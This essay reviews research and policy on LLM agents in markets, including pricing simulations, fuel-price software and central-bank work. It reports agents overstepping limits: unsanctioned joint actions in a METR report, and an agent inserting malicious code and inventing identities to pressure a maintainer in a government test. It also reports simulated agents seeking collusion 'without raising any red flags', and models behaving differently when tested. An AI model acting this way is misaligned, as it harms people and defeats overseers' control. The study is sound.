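Even a simulation that copies a deployed agent exactly goes out of date when the developer replaces the agent's model. Wu and colleagues describe a study of the prisoner's dilemma in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were extremely cooperative and forgave opponents that defected up to 30% of the time, while the newer Llama 3 was more exploitative. Behaviour can also change when the researcher changes nothing, as in another study Wu and colleagues cite, where the same prompt gave different distributions of survey answers at different times.

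Model turnover can affect comparisons within a single paper. Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 for the prisoner's dilemma and V4 Flash for the social network, so differences between the two sets of DeepSeek results may come from the model as well as the setting.

A modest improvement in ability could invalidate a safety limit. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 collaborating agents from 10% to 15%, with Crawley and Tanaka's other base values unchanged, the critical population would fall from 463 to about 90. A limit based on the old model would then be about five times too high.

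Some findings hold when the language model changes. Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level with both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which makes the result more credible for later models than if they had tested only GPT-4. Results that follow directly from the simulation's rules, such as the sales lost when several buyers choose the same seller, should hold longest as models change.

Researchers can check for such changes by repeating the experiment with each new version of the model, using the same prompts and market rules. They can store an open model and use it to reproduce an old result years later. If a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody can rerun the original experiment. If its successor then produces a different result, it is hard to tell whether the agents changed or the first study contained a mistake.

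## Evidence from deployed systems and the use authorities make of simulations

Repeating a simulation shows whether its result is stable, but testing whether the result applies outside the simulation requires observations of real markets and deployed agents. Such observations are still scarce, and the best-known study is of petrol stations whose pricing software predates LLM agents.

### Fuel prices in Germany

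Assad and colleagues (2023) examined how the spread of pricing software affected margins (the price of fuel minus what the station pays for it) at German petrol stations. They did not know when each station had adopted the software, so they inferred the dates from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices. They then compared margins before and after adoption.

According to Frick, margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had adopted the software, but did not change significantly where a station adopted it alone. The percentage increase in the pump price would be smaller. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, for example, an increase of almost a third in its margin would add about 2.5 cents to the price.

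The difference between joint and sole adoption is the most informative part of the result. If the software merely predicted demand better than a manager could, a station that adopted it alone should also have earned more. A gain that appears only when competitors also have the software suggests that the stations compete less hard, but it doesn't show why. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano's laboratory markets, or their developers may have built them to match competitors' prices quickly. Outside researchers cannot force a petrol station to cut its price and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues could with their sellers.

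Inferring adoption adds some uncertainty, because a station that changed its pricing for another reason, such as a new manager, might count as an adopter. Random mistakes of this kind would make the effect look smaller than it is. But if the event that changed a station's pricing also raised its margin, the effect would look too large.

Margins took about two years to rise, which allows for roughly 17,500 hourly price changes, far fewer than Calvano's Q-learning agents or even Frick's faster programs needed. The stations' software therefore probably did not learn from scratch as Q-learning agents do. Frick notes that the pace is consistent with what Byrne and de Roos (2019) found for collusion between people, so the managers who set up and adjusted the software may have done some of the learning. He also warns that the mismatch in speed may cast doubt on the field study as well as the simulations.

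### AI agents with access to real systems

LLM agents are not yet common enough in markets for a similar study of their prices or trades. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Consumers mostly asked agents for recommendations and made the purchase themselves. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

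Much of what is known about agents acting on real systems comes from safety tests and incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in an unsanctioned joint action.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in the same month. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access and switched off the model providers' cyber safeguards. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In the most serious incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Because the institute had switched off the usual safeguards, the 8% does not estimate how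 often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

Both cases point to limits of simulated economies. Most give agents a short list of permitted actions, such as the 19 in the Pokhara town, while an agent with internet access can find actions that its operator never considered. The OpenAI case does not confirm Crawley and Tanaka's critical population, because the number of agents does not increase when agents join a common action.

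Barr said that large banks had found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had agreed. He named no banks and gave no number of incidents, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). He asked for strict authentication, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do.

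In this case, reports from deployed systems prompted the warning. Few simulations could have prompted it, because the program normally specifies whom each agent represents. The simulated used-car market in which one dishonest seller used many accounts is an exception, but even there the buyers' agents had their owners' permission.

### A pricing simulation by Brazilian officials

Authorities have started to run simulations themselves. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, tested whether LLM agents would keep prices high and whether the language of the prompt affected their pricing.

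Two firms sell similar products that cost 2 per unit to make. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

1,400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂

units, and the same formula with the prices swapped applies to firm 2. The competitive price is 6, at which each firm earns 3,200 per round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 8 and earn 3,600 from each. Agents saw the prices and results of the last 20 rounds, and every 20 rounds they reviewed their strategy.

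Neves and Bussmann used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with prompts in English and Portuguese. They used Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, with prompts in Portuguese only. In a neutral prompt, they instructed agents to maximise profit. In an active prompt, they also encouraged agents to explore prices that might earn more. In a third version, agents with the active prompt could exchange messages before setting prices.

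The table gives each firm's median price. The last column applies the profit index from the pricing experiments to the firms' average profits, with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly:

| Prompt | Model and language | Median prices | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Gemini, English | 6.80 and 6.20 | −0.06 |
| Neutral | Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 and 7.00 | 0.74 |
| Neutral | Sabiá, Portuguese | 7.49 and 7.36 | 0.56 |
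| Active | Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 0.43 |
| Active | Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 0.89 |
| Active | Sabiá, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 0.28 |
| Active, with messages | Gemini, English | 6.79 and 6.82 | −0.29 |
| Active, with messages | Gemini, Portuguese | 4.95 and 5.44 | −1.18 |
| Active, with messages | Sabiá, Portuguese | 7.02 and 7.21 | −0.25 |

Gemini agents charged more in Portuguese than in English when they could not exchange messages. When they could, they charged less, and their median prices fell below the competitive level. Neves and Bussmann write that Gemini achieved higher prices and profits in Portuguese when the agents could talk, but their own figures show the opposite. The quantities they report support the figures, since the two firms sold an average of 901 and 827 units per round, compared with 800 at the competitive price.

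Neves and Bussmann draw these results from what they call representative runs, which can't separate the effect of language from chance. They accept that this needs further analysis. Repeating the experiment would have cost little. A basic run of 400 rounds cost about $0.18 with Gemini and $1.51 with Sabiá, so a hundred Gemini runs in each language would have cost around $36. Whether language has an effect matters to an authority in Brazil, where firms may well write their agents' instructions in Portuguese.

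Neves and Bussmann treat prices above 6 as evidence of tacit collusion, but some of their results look more like mistakes. With the active prompt, one Sabiá firm charged 8.90 while its rival charged about 7, and the high price mainly benefited the rival. The higher-priced firm earned roughly 2,200 per round. It could have earned about 3,600 in the next round by cutting its price to about 6.25, if its rival had not reacted.

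The messages are harder to interpret, and an investigator who read only them might wrongly suspect a successful cartel. By round 17, one of the two English-speaking Gemini agents had raised the possibility of collusion, and they had begun to discuss small, predictable price increases. In round 119, one agent noted that sharing price information could look like collusion and asked for alternatives "without raising any red flags". But agents that could talk earned less than competitive firms would in all three combinations of model and language, partly because prices took about 150 rounds to rise above the competitive level.

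Neves and Bussmann ask whether such messages could count as a concerted practice, a legal term for coordination that falls short of an explicit agreement. They want regulators to define which exchanges between AI agents are unacceptable. They use their simulation to support a warning and a call for more research, and report no resulting change to Brazil's rules.

### Central banks and herding

Central banks also worry that agents using similar models might herd in financial markets, all trading in the same direction. In April 2026, the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks of AI, with a focus on herding. It was responding to the Treasury Committee's criticism that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

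This work includes Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, launched on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build an agent-based model of a financial market in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers. They will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules and study how the LLM agents interpret information, divide their capital and respond to constraints over time. The partners aim to find the conditions that make the LLM agents' decisions more or less alike.

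The fixed-rule managers serve as a comparison for the LLM agents. If both kinds of manager sell after the same shock, the shock or the constraints on their portfolios may explain it. If only the LLM agents sell together, the model or its prompt is a more likely cause. The project's poster also lists tests of how agents behave under stress and of interventions that might change their behaviour, with a proof of concept and a report as planned outputs. BIS describes the project as ongoing and gives no results.

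In Kohli's simulation, advisers' risk rules caused market-wide selling. This suggests that the experiment should let managers hold cash or bonds as well as shares, and should give some of them limits on losses or volatility. If managers could only choose among shares, the experiment would miss such selling.

In her June speech, Breeden said the work with BIS and the Bundesbank could also explore remedies. One is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Another is a guardrail similar to a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a sharp price movement, or a kill switch, which would stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised these as research questions and did not announce a new rule.

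Breeden also raised the possibility of a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation that would use current data to show how participants might react to one another. The Bank already runs stress exercises in several rounds, in which financial firms learn what others have done and then respond. Researchers could use these exercises to help validate LLM agents, by giving the agents the same scenario and comparing their decisions with the firms'. But agreement would show only that the agents resemble today's firms, which mostly leave trading decisions to people or older software.

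### Faster runs on bank deposits

Barr's main warning about financial stability concerned bank deposits. He gave it in Milan on 16 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An AI agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign that the bank is in trouble, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, as Infobae reports, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

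An example with invented figures shows why speed matters. Suppose a bank can pay out 15% of its deposits before it has to borrow or sell assets. If customers withdraw 2% a day, it has more than a week to respond. If agents control 20% of the deposits and all withdraw on the same signal, the 15% runs out almost immediately. If only half of that money is withdrawn, the total is 10% and the bank can pay.

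The danger therefore depends on how similar the agents' decisions are, as well as how fast they make them. In the ECB's redemption experiment, copies of one language model acting as investors often split between leaving and staying, which suggests that a shared model need not produce a complete run. But they all decided at the same moment. Agents that manage real deposits could see early withdrawals and follow them, so a run that began with a minority might spread. A simulation of Barr's scenario would need to let agents act in sequence and observe one another.

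As news reports describe it, the deposit warning is based on this reasoning about speed, but simulations appear to have informed another part of the speech. According to Infobae, Barr cited research in which self-learning algorithms colluded or manipulated prices without being instructed to. Such research supports his concern that this could happen, but laboratory results don't show how likely it is in actual markets.

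Barr said he was speaking for himself, so the speech did not change any Federal Reserve rule. The Fed's contacts share some of his concern. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of those surveyed for the Fed's November stability report named AI as a salient risk. They pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure is weak evidence of how many expect agents to cause bank runs.

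### Separate markets and simpler rules

The most far-reaching proposals come from a paper that the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier wrote for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, a yearly meeting of central bankers. He considers an extreme scenario that he calls asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can predict how people will react but people can't predict the agents. His example is the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators took the move for a mistake and only later saw its strength. Brunnermeier argues that a central bank could misjudge the moves of agents trading against it in the same way.

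He proposes to split financial markets into separate venues, one for slow and simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If AI trading failed, people could still trade in the slower market. He accepts that this would make markets less efficient in normal times. In Scholl's simulated market, for instance, a sale moves the price further when fewer investors can take the other side, so two small venues might each be more volatile than one large one. Researchers could measure the lost efficiency by simulating the same traders first in one market and then in two.

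Separate venues would also make it safer to switch AI trading off. Brunnermeier calls the kill switch partly an illusion, because automated traders supply most of the liquidity in modern markets. Stopping them suddenly could leave firms with half-finished hedges and nobody to trade with. If a second market were still running, the regulator could let essential trades move there. Brunnermeier also thinks AI traders could exploit circuit breakers, for example by triggering a halt to shut out competitors or by positioning themselves to profit when trading resumes. Breeden's researchers could test for both.

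He suggests countering collusion by holding firms liable for the outcome and making them prove they did not collude, since there may be no messages or readable intentions to use as evidence. He would also use frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and then execute them together, so that traders find it harder to spot and punish a competitor that stops colluding. Chupilkin's call market works similarly but did not suit every model, so batch auctions could make some agents trade less efficiently.

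Brunnermeier would also require traders to use different kinds of AI. Keppo's pricing experiments provide some evidence that this could limit high prices, but Kohli's simulation suggests it may do little to prevent simultaneous selling.

His case for simpler rules starts from how easily an agent can exploit a detailed one. Banks often measure risk by value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on 1% of days. The measure does not reflect how large the loss is on those days, so of two portfolios with the same value-at-risk, one might lose 10 million and the other 500 million. An agent told to maximise returns within a value-at-risk limit may find the one with the larger potential loss without intending to deceive.

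A simple rule, such as a fixed limit on how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, leaves fewer gaps of this kind. Brunnermeier draws on a mathematical result by Carroll (2015) about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do and wants protection against the worst case. Under the model's assumptions, the best contract pays the employee a fixed share of output. But Brunnermeier acknowledges that simple rules "tax good and bad risk alike", so banks would also have to give up some safe and useful business.

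Simulations informed these proposals. Brunnermeier cites Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators as evidence that AI traders could manipulate prices undetected, and the ECB's simulated fund as evidence that the type of AI affects how closely agents coordinate. Neither experiment tested separate markets or simpler rules, and he describes his policy ideas as speculative preparation for a bad scenario. Rajan, the economist who discussed the paper at the symposium, called these ideas "intended to generate debate". In *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, he also points out that differences in design and training make AI systems less able to coordinate, and asks whether AI poses a new kind of problem when people are already hard to understand.

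Brunnermeier sees agent-based models as tools for exploring scenarios and stress-testing markets. He doubts that they can predict the effect of a new rule, because the agents may change their behaviour in response to it, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. The usual remedy is to model people's underlying goals, which stay the same when the rule changes, but nobody can yet read such goals reliably from a neural network.

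An authority testing a circuit breaker in a simulation would therefore have to let the agents train under it before measuring its effect. Supervisors would still need to check the simulated behaviour against trading records, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem both Breeden and Brunnermeier raise.
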